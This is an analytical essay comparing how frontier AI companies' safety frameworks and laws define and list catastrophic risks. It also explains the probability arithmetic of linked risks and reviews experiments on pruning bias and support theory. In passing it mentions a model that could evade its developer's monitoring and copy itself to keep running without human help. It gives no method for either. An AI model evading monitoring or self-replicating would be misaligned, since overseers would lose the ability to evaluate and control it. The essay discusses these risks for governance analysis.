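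Meta works in the opposite direction, starting with an outcome it wants to prevent. It then writes threat scenarios that could produce that outcome, identifies the capabilities each scenario needs, and finally designs tests. One such outcome is an AI system that finds and reliably exploits critical unknown flaws in popular software, causing mass casualties or major financial loss. In the matching scenario, the flaws would take a team of human experts a month or more to find. Meta's staff then assess whether the model could substantially contribute to that scenario.

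OpenAI's framework starts from capabilities and Meta's starts from harmful outcomes, but the two approaches overlap. OpenAI's first criterion also requires a causal pathway to harm, and Meta ends up testing capabilities. The starting point still affects which risks a company is likely to miss.

A company that starts from capabilities can miss harms that depend more on how people use a model than on how capable it is. A mediocre model could do great damage if hospitals connected it to their drug pumps. Google DeepMind treats a model's risk as acceptable under its framework if the model is below all of the thresholds. The company considers the scale of a release when it assesses the remaining risk, but only after the model has reached a threshold. This fits Ziosi and colleagues' finding that developers' frameworks give less systematic attention to deployment. Google DeepMind has other safety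 practices for other risks.

Starting from outcomes depends on someone thinking of the right ones, and Meta acknowledges that it can't claim to have anticipated every threat scenario. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how companies typically begin with the most severe outcomes, such as destructive attacks on critical infrastructure. One way to find these, according to the report, is to study past catastrophes such as the Morris Worm of 1988 or NotPetya, a destructive cyberattack in 2017. Famous cases are well documented, but relying on them could plausibly skew testing toward similar attacks, because companies have less to work from when a form of attack has no famous precedent. The report doesn't measure whether this happens.

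Meta stopped trying to list the possible catastrophes from loss of control because many of them may not be foreseeable. Its research suggested that many routes to loss of control involve the same few failures, so it named two failures as the outcomes to prevent: losing the ability to evaluate a model before release, and losing the ability to monitor it in use. In effect, Meta built the category around common causes, which critics say risk lists obscure.

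The other companies also note common causes. OpenAI warns that a model able to evade its monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. Google DeepMind describes AI research ability as a risk factor in several pathways, and Anthropic expects that automated AI research could make all the other threats on its list develop very quickly. So the suspicion that lists hide interactions is only partly right for these frameworks. They do warn about interactions, but they put the warnings inside individual entries, as the NIST and TC260 lists do.

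### Persuasion leaves one list and manipulation joins another

Two changes in 2025 come close to natural experiments, in which one condition changes while much else stays the same. In April, OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories. In September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation, which *DeepMind expands Frontier Safety Framework with new AI risk domains* called the most significant change in that version of the framework. If categories drive testing, work on these risks should have shrunk at OpenAI and grown at Google DeepMind.

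OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit its criteria for tracked categories, including the definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It still banned the use of its products to manipulate political views, investigated influence operations, and supported standards for tracing where content comes from. But OpenAI promises in the framework to publish test results for each tracked category with every major release. That promise no longer covers persuasion, and the framework no longer sets thresholds for it.

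The subject returned thirteen months later, in May 2026, when OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with new laws (OpenAI, 2026). Harmful manipulation is one of the framework's four categories. The other three have tables with three tiers of risk, but manipulation has a short paragraph, in which OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. OpenAI was still in the early stages of developing a way to assess the risk. In the first version of the *Preparedness Framework*, persuasion had been a tracked category with a four-level scale.

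Removing the category in 2025 may have taken away the pressure to measure persuasion, which could explain the missing tiers in 2026. Another possibility is that persuasion is hard to measure, which could explain both the removal and the missing tiers. Google DeepMind's experience somewhat favors the second explanation. Seven months after adding manipulation, it still labelled the threshold exploratory and described the research as at an early stage.

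Google DeepMind's addition nevertheless created duties. The threshold describes a model that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, in ways that could reasonably result in severe harm. The company must now assess each new frontier model against it before the first external release, set an alert threshold that gives early warning, and prepare a response if a model reaches that alert threshold. It recommends the same level of security against theft for a model that reaches the manipulation threshold as for one that helps with biological weapons. One reason it gives for not recommending stronger security is that manipulation would do its damage more slowly.

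A framework can show that a company has to test for something, but not how much effort the company puts into the testing. The order of events also does not prove that the new category came before the interest in manipulation, because Google DeepMind may have added the category when its researchers were already working on the subject, and for that reason.

The law may also explain why some companies list manipulation as a risk. The EU's code of practice, finished in July 2025, includes harmful manipulation among the four risks that every signatory must assess, and Google signed it. Meta declined to sign, and manipulation is not one of the three domains in its framework. OpenAI, which follows the code, brought manipulation back in a document written for compliance. This pattern is consistent with companies listing manipulation because of the code, but it covers only three companies, and they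 differ in many other ways, including how much of their business is social media.

### The EU code as a hybrid

Every signatory to the EU code must cover at least the four risks it specifies. Signatories also search for other risks that the drafters may have left out, guided by broad types such as threats to public health or fundamental rights. Because the code requires scenarios and modelling for both the specified risks and any others found, it combines, as written, the breadth of a list with the detail of a scenario.

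In its compliance document, OpenAI describes a broad search for risks that draws on its own research, outside experts, industry bodies and governments. The search ends with the same four risks that the code already specifies.

Perhaps no other risk was serious enough. But the code also gives companies a reason not to find one, because reporting a fifth risk creates extra work that a competitor can avoid by looking less carefully. One company's result isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations, and OpenAI's document is a public summary, so a fuller version may contain more.

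That caveat also applies to the missing tiers for manipulation, even though the code calls for measurable tiers for each specified risk. The legal category clearly led to a heading and an explanation but not, at least in public, to the kind of testing OpenAI does for cybersecurity. Nuclear and radiological risks also came back, as part of CBRN, but OpenAI still builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats.

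Future risk lists may become more alike because METR (2025) has published a template framework that any company can copy. The template draws mainly on the EU code and, to a lesser extent, on California's law and existing company policies. METR warned that it does not consider the template state of the art or believe that the template reduces risks to acceptable levels, but a company short of time might still use it.

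Companies also influence governments. GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for the EU's AI Act and for laws in California and New York. When a company's list resembles the law, it is therefore hard to tell whether the company followed the law or lawmakers started from companies' lists.

### California's single incident

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI's compliance document gives the threshold for a catastrophic risk as a material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, "arising from a single incident".

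The law sets a much lower threshold for the amount of harm than OpenAI's own framework does. Even if "thousands" of casualties means only 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means only $200 billion, OpenAI's figures are 40 and 200 times as high. The law therefore covers many accidents that would be too small to qualify as severe harm under the *Preparedness Framework*. But the law also requires all of the harm to come from one incident, which OpenAI's definition of severe harm does not.

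Suppose that criminals use a model to run scams that take $2,000 from each of 600,000 people over a year, for a total of $1.2 billion. That loss exceeds the threshold only if the whole campaign counts as one incident, because each theft on its own is far below it. Meta avoids this problem by listing large-scale fraud as a catastrophic outcome, so the losses of many victims can be added together.

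Slow-building harms with no clear beginning, such as a loss of trust in elections, fit the definition even less well, because they may involve no deaths or property damage and can't be traced to a single incident. OpenAI's compliance document does include influence operations, but the EU code is the more likely reason, since the document combines the two laws' definitions.

The OpenAI and Meta frameworks require a harm to be immediate *or* impossible to remedy, so a slow harm can still qualify if nobody could reverse it. OpenAI applied this reasoning to self-improvement, which it described as potentially irremediable. Meta acknowledges that its criteria exclude some catastrophic harms that unfold gradually or could be partly repaired, and leaves these to its other safety processes.

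California's definition does not forbid work on slow harms, and it may have little effect on companies' priorities. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deals with the legal definition in separate documents, and OpenAI still treats the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The definition matters more for accountability, because a developer that ignored slow harms entirely could still publish a framework that covers every catastrophic risk as California defines it.

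### The case for short lists

The companies' main argument for a short list is that it helps them focus. OpenAI set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. Anthropic wants its policy to cover the central measures against the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most, rather than expand to address every legal obligation.

This argument is fairly convincing because each tracked category needs a threat model, tests that experts keep up to date, thresholds, safeguards and a review before major releases. Astra's monitoring alone took about a fifth more computing. A company that tried to do all this for each of the MIT repository's 24 subdomains would probably do most of them badly, or lower its standards until the work meant little.

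Measurability is the next reason, because a threshold can hold up a release only if someone can tell whether a model has reached it. Meta presents its criteria as a way to keep its framework practical and its decisions tied to evidence. After a recent change, Anthropic's recommendations call for "a strong argument" that the risk is low, because the company can't yet specify which evaluations and safeguards will be right for future models. It acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what a good argument looks like.

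Precision also makes a law easier to enforce. A court can count deaths and add up repair bills, but it would struggle to decide whether a model had damaged society in general. But SB 53 concerns harms that have not happened yet, and people can still argue about whether a harm was foreseeable. A precise definition also has little effect unless someone outside the company applies it. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, found that the framework still relies on the company's own judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

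These reasons favor risks that are sudden and easy to test, but neither quality makes a risk more important. OpenAI's second list, its Research Categories, is a reasonable compromise. The company commits to developing threat models and better tests for these categories, and it can promote a category once it understands the risk well enough.

The first version of OpenAI's framework had a category called Model Autonomy. In 2025 the company split it into self-improvement, long-range autonomy, and a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. OpenAI set thresholds for self-improvement and a rule for halting development. It moved the other two to a second list, called Research Categories, because it considered their threat models too immature for the same scrutiny.

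## What probability theory says about overlapping and linked risks

Companies that follow the EU code of practice have to assess their overall risk as well as each individual risk. Probability theory has exact rules for combining individual estimates into an overall figure, and people can easily break them in three ways.

One problem is double counting, which happens when someone adds up a list in which the blackout from the stolen-weights story appears under two headings. Clearer definitions can prevent this.

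Even when two events are clearly distinct, if both can happen in the same year, adding their probabilities overstates the chance of at least one. For example, a year with both a cyberattack and a biological attack would be counted twice.

The remaining mistake is to treat linked events as *independent*, meaning that one happening does not change the probability of the other. Stolen weights could help with both attacks, so learning that one had happened should raise the estimate for the other. An analyst who ignores this link will underestimate the chance that both happen, often badly.

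### Inclusion-exclusion and the bounds

For two events A and B, the *inclusion-exclusion* formula is:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

P stands for "the probability of", and "A or B" includes the case where both occur. Adding P(A) and P(B) counts that case twice, so the formula subtracts it once.

NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) covers the special cases. Suppose two risks each have a probability of 10%. If they can never occur together, the chance of at least one is 20%. If they are independent, both occur 1% of the time, and the chance of at least one is 19%. If they always occur together, it is 10%. A list that gives only the two separate probabilities is consistent with all three answers.

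With three events, the formula adds the single probabilities, subtracts the probability of each pair, and adds back the probability of all three. A list of 24 risks has more than 16 million possible combinations, and nobody is likely to estimate them all. But there are bounds that need only the separate probabilities. The chance that at least one listed event occurs is:

- no less than the largest single probability
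- no more than the sum of the probabilities, or 1 if the sum is greater than 1

These bounds can be too wide to be useful. If each of the MIT repository's 24 subdomains had a 5% chance of producing a disaster, the sum would be 120%, and the chance of at least one disaster could be anywhere from 5% to 100%. The chance would be 71% if the disasters were independent, but that precise figure depends entirely on assuming they are.

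Adding the probabilities of the listed events gives exactly the expected number of those events, however closely they are linked. If the damage from each event doesn't depend on whether the others occur, multiplying each probability by the damage from that event and adding the results gives the expected harm. The sum of the probabilities is also close to the chance of at least one event when the events are independent and rare. Stamatelatos and colleagues consider this approximation accurate for independent events with probabilities below about 10%, but they recommend a better method when the sum is above 10%.

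### A worked example with stolen weights

Suppose a list has three entries: cyberattack, biological attack and mass fraud. There is a 10% chance that someone steals a powerful model's weights over some period. If the theft happens, each of the three events has a 50% chance of happening, and if it doesn't, each has a 5% chance. In either case, the three events are independent of each other. These numbers are illustrative.

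Each entry on the list then has a probability of 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 9.5%, and the three add up to 28.5%. The actual chance of at least one event depends on whether theft occurs. With theft, the chance that none of the three occurs is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so the chance of at least one is 87.5%. Without theft, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. Weighting these by 10% and 90% gives an overall chance of 21.6%.

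| Outcome | Adding the entries | Assuming independence | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least one event | 28.5% | 25.9% | 21.6% |
| Both events in a given pair | – | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| All three events | – | 0.09% | 1.26% |

When risks tend to occur together, assuming they are independent overstates the chance that at least one occurs and understates the chance that all of them do. Lambert (1975), in *Fault Trees for Decision Making in Systems Analysis*, showed the same pattern in machines. When parts tend to fail together, assuming independence makes a system that needs every part look less reliable than it is, and a system that needs only one working part look more reliable than it is. In the example, the error is much larger for the chance that all three events occur, which is about 15 times the figure calculated by assuming independence.

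Double counting would add another error. If half of the cyberattacks hit critical infrastructure and the list also counted those attacks under a separate heading, the sum would rise to 33.3%, but the chance of at least one event would stay at 21.6%.

The understated combinations matter most if the events make one another worse. In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) observe that researchers often study the drivers of global catastrophe, including advanced AI, in isolation, although they are connected. They discuss *compound risk*, the risk of disasters in which several hazards occur at once and may do more damage than they would separately. Suppose each event in the example does one unit of damage, but all three together do 100 units instead of three, perhaps because hospitals have to handle an epidemic without power or working payment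 systems. The extra 97 units, at a probability of 1.26%, add 1.22 units of expected damage, over four times the 0.285 units you get by adding up the entries.

### Ranking risks and ranking remedies

The three risks tie at 9.5%, so the list gives no reason to start with any one of them. It also leaves out theft, as a list sorted by impact on the public might. But if a funder could stop one thing completely, stopping theft would most reduce the chance that at least one event happens.

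| Remedy | At least one event | Two or more events | Expected number of events |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21.6% | 5.7% | 0.285 |
| Abolish one listed risk | 16.3% | 2.7% | 0.19 |
| Prevent theft | 14.3% | 0.7% | 0.15 |

Abolishing mass fraud, for example, would reduce the chance that at least one listed event occurs by 5.3 percentage points. This is less than the 9.5 points someone would expect from adding up the list, because another listed event would still occur in many of the cases where the fraud would have occurred.

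The advantage of preventing theft depends on the numbers, and fairly small changes can reverse it:

- If the probability of theft were below about 6.9% instead of 10%, abolishing one listed risk would reduce the chance of at least one event more.
- If security measures only halved the probability of theft, the chance of at least one event would be 17.9%, which is worse than the 16.3% from abolishing one listed risk. Measures that halved one listed risk would do worse still, at 18.9%.
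- If a biological attack were more than 1.8 times as harmful as each of the other two events, and the harms simply added up, abolishing biological attacks would prevent more expected harm than preventing theft.

The last of these reversals seems quite likely in practice, since a biological attack could kill far more people than a fraud. The example also assumes that theft *causes* the higher probability of attacks. If weak security caused both, and attackers could get what they needed by taking the company's know-how instead, securing the weights would achieve much less. The example therefore shows that ranking risks by size can leave the best remedy out of the comparison, but it is not a good argument that weight security should come first.

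Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, make the general case for ranking remedies. A large risk may be very expensive to reduce, so they compare actions by how much each one lowers the probability of catastrophe per unit of cost. By that measure, preventing theft in the example is better than abolishing a listed risk unless it costs more than about 1.4 times as much. Choosing actions within a budget is a knapsack problem, like finding the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag. The best set may leave out a valuable action because it would use too much of the budget.

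Baum and Barrett also point out that one action can reduce several risks, such as keeping spare capacity in supply chains, which helps in many kinds of disaster. The relative sizes of two risks matter less when an action reduces both, but they matter a lot when it reduces one and increases the other. Scoring each risk separately does not show this conflict.

Even a ranked list of remedies can mislead, because the value of a remedy depends on which others the funder has already bought. Suppose two security measures would each prevent theft completely. Either one alone lowers the chance of at least one event by 7.3 percentage points, to 14.3%, so they take the top two places. But buying both leaves the chance at 14.3%, because the second has no theft left to prevent. Buying one of them and eliminating a listed risk would lower it to 9.8%.

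Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, reached a similar conclusion about remedies whose uncertain benefits are correlated. Funding them in order of priority until the money runs out does not reduce risk as much as the budget allows. Cox found that scoring systems in homeland security, environmental management and information security ignored these correlations, and recommended choosing remedies together as a portfolio. Keisler and Linkov, in *Managing a Portfolio of Risks*, likewise say that traditional approaches deal with single sources of risk or combine several using simplified methods such as addition.

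### How fault trees handle a common cause

Fault trees can show shared causes. The *top event* is the unwanted outcome at the top of the tree. An *OR gate* means that any one of the causes below it is enough, and an *AND gate* means that all of them are necessary.

In the example, the top event is "at least one of the three events", and an OR gate connects it to cyberattack, biological attack and mass fraud. Each of these has its own OR gate below it, because criminals can succeed without stolen weights (5%) or with them. The route with stolen weights is an AND gate that requires both the theft (10%) and success in using the weights (about 47%). Combining that 47% with the 5% gives the 50% in the example. The same theft therefore appears in three branches of the tree.

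The analyst must treat these as one event. Someone who multiplied the branches together to find the chance that all three attacks occur through theft would count the 10% chance of theft three times and get a result 100 times too small. Lambert describes the algebra that prevents this error. It represents each event by a variable that equals 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Since 1 × 1 = 1 and 0 × 0 = 0, multiplying a variable by itself doesn't change it, so a repeated event is counted only once.

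The tree also helps rank remedies. One measure that Lambert covers, Birnbaum importance, is the probability of the top event if a given cause is certain, minus its probability if that cause is impossible. For theft this is 87.5% − 14.3%, or about 73 percentage points. Multiplying by the 10% probability of theft gives the 7.3-point reduction from preventing theft. Lambert compared several such measures and found that they sometimes ranked the same components differently, so an analyst has to decide what the ranking is for before choosing a measure.

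Engineers took up this problem early because a single cause can disable a system and its backups together. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, says the nuclear industry has led the work, starting with guidance in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Suppose ten backup pumps each have a 1% chance of failing. If they are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10²⁰. If 1% of each pump's failure probability comes from a cause that disables all of them, such as a shared design flaw, the chance is about 1 in 10,000. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reports that a higher potential for common-cause failure is often a substantial part of why a deficiency at a plant matters for risk.

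Stamatelatos and colleagues advise analysts to extend a fault tree far enough to show shared supports such as power and cooling water. Analysts can still allow for a shared cause that nobody can trace in detail. PTC's *Common Cause Analysis*, part of a software manual, does this by replacing each component's failure with an OR gate that combines the component's own failure with failures it shares with others. Lambert describes programs from the 1970s that searched for combinations of failures with the same location, manufacturing process or maintenance procedure.

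An analyst can't build a fault tree just by joining the entries of a list. Engineers often make tables of the ways each component can fail and the effects of each failure, but Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that combining these tables produces an erroneous model. A fault tree needs all the immediate causes of each event, and a table that starts from individual components may omit some of them. Lambert adds that a fault tree can predict a system's failure probability only if the data are accurate, the tree includes every significant way to fail, and each event either happens or doesn't. A break-in fits the last condition much better than a gradual loss of public trust does.

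### When a list is enough

A list of probabilities works well if the risks are rare and nearly independent, and each remedy affects only one of them. Suppose three independent risks have probabilities of 3%, 2% and 1%. These add up to 6%, and the chance that at least one occurs is 5.9%. Eliminating the largest risk lowers that chance by 2.9 percentage points, while eliminating the smallest lowers it by just under 1 point. If the harms are equally severe, and the remedies equally effective and equally expensive, the remedies rank in the same order as the risks. A fault tree would take more work and lead to the same choice.

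Adding "theft of model weights" as a fourth entry would not make the list in the worked example behave this way. Theft would rank first, at 10%, and people would be less likely to overlook it. But the sum would rise to 38.5%, while the chance of at least one of the four events would be only 22.8%, and the list would count theft alongside the harms it leads to. A separate list of causes, like the European Commission's list of risk sources, avoids that problem, but someone would still have to estimate how much each cause raises the probability of each harm.

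## Experiments on splitting, merging and omitting categories

People's estimates of how likely an event is often change when it is described differently or filed under another heading, even though in probability theory its chance stays the same. Psychologists have tested this by giving people the same set of faults, diagnoses or investments, divided up in different ways. None of these experiments concerned AI, but people do similar tasks with a risk list when they judge how likely each entry is or decide how many resources it should get.

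### The car that will not start

The classic experiment, *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978, reprinted in 2012), showed people a fault tree for a car that fails to start. Participants imagined 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and estimated how many of the delays came from each branch, so their answers had to add up to 100 (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, *Facts vs. Fears*, 1980).

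One group of 93 college students saw a tree with six branches for named causes and a seventh for "all other problems". Another 29 saw a pruned tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. In the instructions, the researchers warned both groups that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility. They then repeated the task with garage mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

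| Branch | Students, full tree | Students, pruned tree | Mechanics, full tree | Mechanics, pruned tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | 41.0% | 48.3% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | 9.6% | 22.9% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | 5.1% | 7.3% |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 10.8% | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 24.8% | – |
| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 2.5% | – |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 6.0% | 21.5% |
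| "All other", with full adjustment | – | 46.8% | – | 44.1% |

To be consistent with the first group, students with the pruned tree should have put 46.8% under "all other problems", the total that group gave to that branch and the three missing ones. They put only 14.0% there and gave most of the difference to the battery, the fuel system and the engine. Another 26 students saw a tree without the battery, fuel system and engine branches instead, and they gave "all other problems" 22.7% when the consistent answer was 61.1%. Psychologists call this *pruning bias*, the tendency to give too little probability to "all other causes" when specific causes are removed from a list. The 46.8% comes from other students' guesses, not repair records, so it is a standard of consistency rather than accuracy.

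Slovic and colleagues described the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students, but the mechanics did a little better than that suggests. They moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", compared with 16% and 28% for the two groups of students. But there were only 13 mechanics in one group and 16 in the other, so the experiment provides little evidence about how far expertise helps.

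In a second experiment, people who saw a pruned tree also thought the car was less likely to fail. This suggests that a short list can make the whole danger seem smaller, as well as hiding the missing entries. Slovic and colleagues also worried about the opposite effect. An engineer who explains all the improbable ways that nuclear waste could escape from a salt bed may leave the audience more frightened, because they hadn't realized so many things could go wrong.

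The experiments also varied how much detail people saw and how the branches were divided. People who saw only the name of a branch judged it about as troublesome as people who saw its contents spelled out. But participants assigned about 30% more of the blame to the same set of problems when it was presented as two branches instead of one. If risk lists work the same way, splitting a risk across two headings would raise its perceived importance more than adding a long explanation under one.

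### Why people overlook what is missing

Participants in Russo and Kolzow's *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) had clear expectations about what makes a fault tree credible, but none of the pruning bias came from these expectations. Russo and Kolzow tested for this because a reader who assumes that a tree omits only trivial causes could sensibly give "all other problems" a small share. They varied how credible the story behind the tree was.

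Russo and Kolzow found two other causes. The larger was *availability*, meaning how easily examples come to mind. "Ignition system" brings specific faults to mind, while "all other problems" brings very few. The other was ambiguity about where a fault belongs. Someone who thinks of a corroded battery cable may count it under "battery" even if it was meant to go elsewhere, so the named branches take in faults that should have gone to the leftover one.

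*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) found that asking people to think of missing causes they might otherwise overlook can backfire. People who came up with more causes of failure gave "all other problems" a smaller share than people who came up with fewer. Producing a long list felt difficult, and they apparently took the difficulty as a sign that other causes were rare.

This applied mainly to people who knew relatively little about the subject. Those who knew more judged by the causes they had recalled, not by how hard it was to recall them. They also showed less pruning bias to begin with, though they still did not adjust completely. So if a workshop asks for ten unlisted AI risks, non-specialists who struggle to think of the last few might feel reassured, while specialists judge by the risks the group named.

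Naming the missing possibilities outright is more reliable. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford the same short case about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them divided 100% between gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. The doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50%, while those with the long list gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although both figures cover the same possibilities. Gastroenteritis fell from 31% on the short list to 16% on the long one.

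### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler developed a general account of such results. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of *support*, which is roughly how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. If A and B are descriptions of two possibilities, exactly one of which is true, the judged probability of A is:

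P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A) is the support for A and s(B) is the support for B. Suppose a reader is guessing the cause of the next serious AI accident, and "a cyberattack" has 4 units of support while "something else" has 6. The reader will put the chance of a cyberattack at 4/10, or 40%. If someone then replaces "something else" with a list of specific causes, the support for those causes might total 12. The estimate for a cyberattack would then fall to 4/16, or 25%, even though the reader has no new evidence about cyberattacks.

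Tversky and Koehler called this replacement *unpacking*. They explained its effect by assuming that a general description has no more support than the same event spelled out as "this, that or the other", which has no more support than its parts have combined when people assess them separately. Redelmeier and colleagues compare this to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the map gets more detailed.

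In Tversky and Koehler's best-known example, people put the chance that a death was due to natural causes at 58%. Estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. These three categories together cover the same deaths as "natural causes", so the totals should match.

Psychologists call it *subadditivity* when people's probability estimates for the parts of an event add up to more than their estimate for the whole. Redelmeier and colleagues described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each of them to estimate the probability of one of four outcomes, such as dying in hospital or living for more than ten years. Exactly one of the four had to happen, so the probabilities should have added up to 100%. The average estimates were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%.

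The formula shows how probability estimates can add up to more than 100%. Suppose three possibilities each have 4 units of support when considered alone, but "either of the other two" has only 6 units instead of 8. People will then judge each possibility to be 40% likely (4 out of 10), for a total of 120%. Each estimate is too high because the alternatives are grouped together instead of being considered separately.

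Redelmeier and colleagues attribute the Tel Aviv result to attention. Forgetting is not a good explanation, since no physician forgets that a patient might live for between one and ten years. AI experts may likewise know every entry on a list well and still overrate whichever one they are considering.

Redelmeier and colleagues tested whether people inflate the probability of whatever a researcher asks about, using 149 medical students in Toronto. Half estimated the chance that a patient would survive his stay in hospital, and half the chance that the same patient would die there. The averages were 78% and 21%, so the inflation disappeared when there were only two possibilities, both clearly stated. But *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, discusses experiments in which estimates for two opposite possibilities didn't add up to 100%, and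 in which parts sometimes added up to less than the whole. It proposes an extension of support theory to cover these cases.

Tversky and Koehler also found that subadditivity is weaker when people judge frequencies instead of probabilities. Asking "in how many of 100 such cases?" may therefore give slightly better totals than asking "how likely is it?", and a survey designer could easily make that change.

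### Looking for a lost hunter

People who plan searches for missing persons use a procedure much like scoring a risk list. They draw a search area on a map, divide it into segments and give each one a probability. They also give some probability to everywhere outside the area, which they call the "rest of the world". According to *Cognition in the woods* (Hill, 2012), when someone isn't found in reasonable time, the most common reason is that the person had left the search area and the planners were too slow to look beyond it.

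Hill gave a map and a story about a missing deer hunter to 32 searchers, who had planned an average of about 26 searches each. They first estimated the chances that the hunter was inside and outside the area. Half then gave a probability for each of five segments inside the area, while the other half went through five ways he could have got out. Everyone then repeated the overall estimates.

The planners who had considered ways out raised their estimate for the rest of the world from 19% to 22%. Those who had considered the segments lowered theirs from 16% to 14%. The difference between the groups was statistically significant but small, and only 11 of the 32 planners showed an unpacking effect.

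The sums were much further off. Estimates for the five ways out added up to an average of 72%, almost four times the 19% that the same planners had first given for the hunter being outside. Estimates for the five segments added up to 107%. In total, 25 of the 32 planners gave estimates for the parts that added up to more than their original estimate of the whole.

The planners had just given five estimates totalling 72%, but when Hill asked them directly for the overall chance, they still put it at about 22%. Going through the list had barely changed their overall judgment. This suggests that, with AI risk lists, people who add up scores for each entry are a greater concern than people who read the entries and then form a general view.

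Even so, small errors in the starting estimate can affect what a search team does. Suppose a team searches the whole area, with a 70% chance of finding the hunter if he is there, and doesn't find him. If the team had started with a 20% probability that he was in the rest of the world, Bayes' theorem (the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence) would raise this to 45%. If it had started with 10%, the result would be only 27%, and the team might well search the same woods again. A company that gives "risks we haven't thought of" a very low probability could likewise stay focused on its named risks for too long.

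More experienced planners were not clearly less prone to the unpacking effect. Eight of the 16 showed it, compared with three of the 16 less experienced planners, though the difference was not statistically significant. Search teams average several people's estimates partly to cancel out individual biases, but averaging can't remove a bias that most of the team shares. Teams also have software that corrects totals for subadditivity, but Hill points out that this doesn't undo the unpacking effect, because the entries that someone spelled out will still have too large a share.

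Hill suggested that half of a planning team could unpack the search area while the other half unpacks the rest of the world. That seems worth trying with AI risks too, with some reviewers starting from the list and others from ways it could be incomplete. But Hill didn't test the idea, and warned that spending too much time on possibilities outside the search area could lead a team to abandon the right area too early.

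### From judgments to choices and budgets

A distorted estimate matters more if it changes what someone does. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 148 medical students whether they would order a head scan for a woman with a fever and a headache. Every student read that many diagnoses were possible. Half saw only sinusitis as an example, and the others saw a longer list that also included a brain infection and bleeding around the brain. In the first group, 20% recommended a scan, compared with 32% in the second.

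The students may have taken the longer list as a hint from whoever wrote the case. Redelmeier and colleagues argued that this kind of explanation couldn't account for all their results, since the Tel Aviv physicians knew that their own colleagues were judging the other outcomes. That explanation seems harder to rule out for the scans.

The way a list groups options can also affect how people divide money among them, even when they don't estimate any probabilities. *Partition dependence* is the tendency of probability judgments, choices and budgets to change with how the same options are grouped. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) traced it to a bias toward even splits. In one of their studies, people choosing candies from three bowls tended to spread their choices across the bowls as well as across the kinds of candy.

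Tannenbaum, Fox and Goldstein illustrate the bias with retirement savings in *Partitioning Menus to Nudge Single-item Choice*. One firm offers its employees domestic stocks, international stocks and bonds, while another offers stocks, domestic bonds and international bonds. Employees who split their money equally among the options will have two-thirds of it in stocks at the first firm but only one-third at the second, even if they have the same attitude to risk.

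Tannenbaum and colleagues also cite work by Bardolet, Fox and Lovallo (2011), who found partition dependence in how companies allocate capital. This is the closest example in this literature to a funder's decision, because companies have real money at stake and employ people to think about how to allocate it. But real budgets are harder to interpret than experiments. A company may create a separate division because it already plans to invest heavily in that business, so the division could be a result of the spending rather than its cause. The same problem arises with any AI funder that writes its own list.

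Most risk decisions are harder to divide than a savings plan. A testing team with time for one more evaluation this month, for example, has to pick a single risk rather than split its time evenly among several. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested whether grouping still matters when people can pick only one option. They gave 299 online participants four menus (charities, films, books and magazines), each with six items in two categories of three. For each participant, one category appeared as three separate entries and the other as a single entry naming all three of its items. Participants wrote down the one item they wanted, and the researchers gave some of them one of their choices as a prize.

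Although all participants saw the same six names, listing a category's items separately raised its share of choices by 36 percentage points on average. When animal charities were listed separately, 85% of participants chose one, compared with 53% when they shared one entry. For behavioral science books, the share rose from 32% to 79%.

Tannenbaum and colleagues tested two explanations. One was that people pay more attention to items with their own entries. Attention makes bad options look worse, so separate entries should then make people *less* likely to choose something unpleasant, but the researchers found no support for this. The other was that people take a separate entry as a sign that many others choose that item, and three further experiments consistently supported it.

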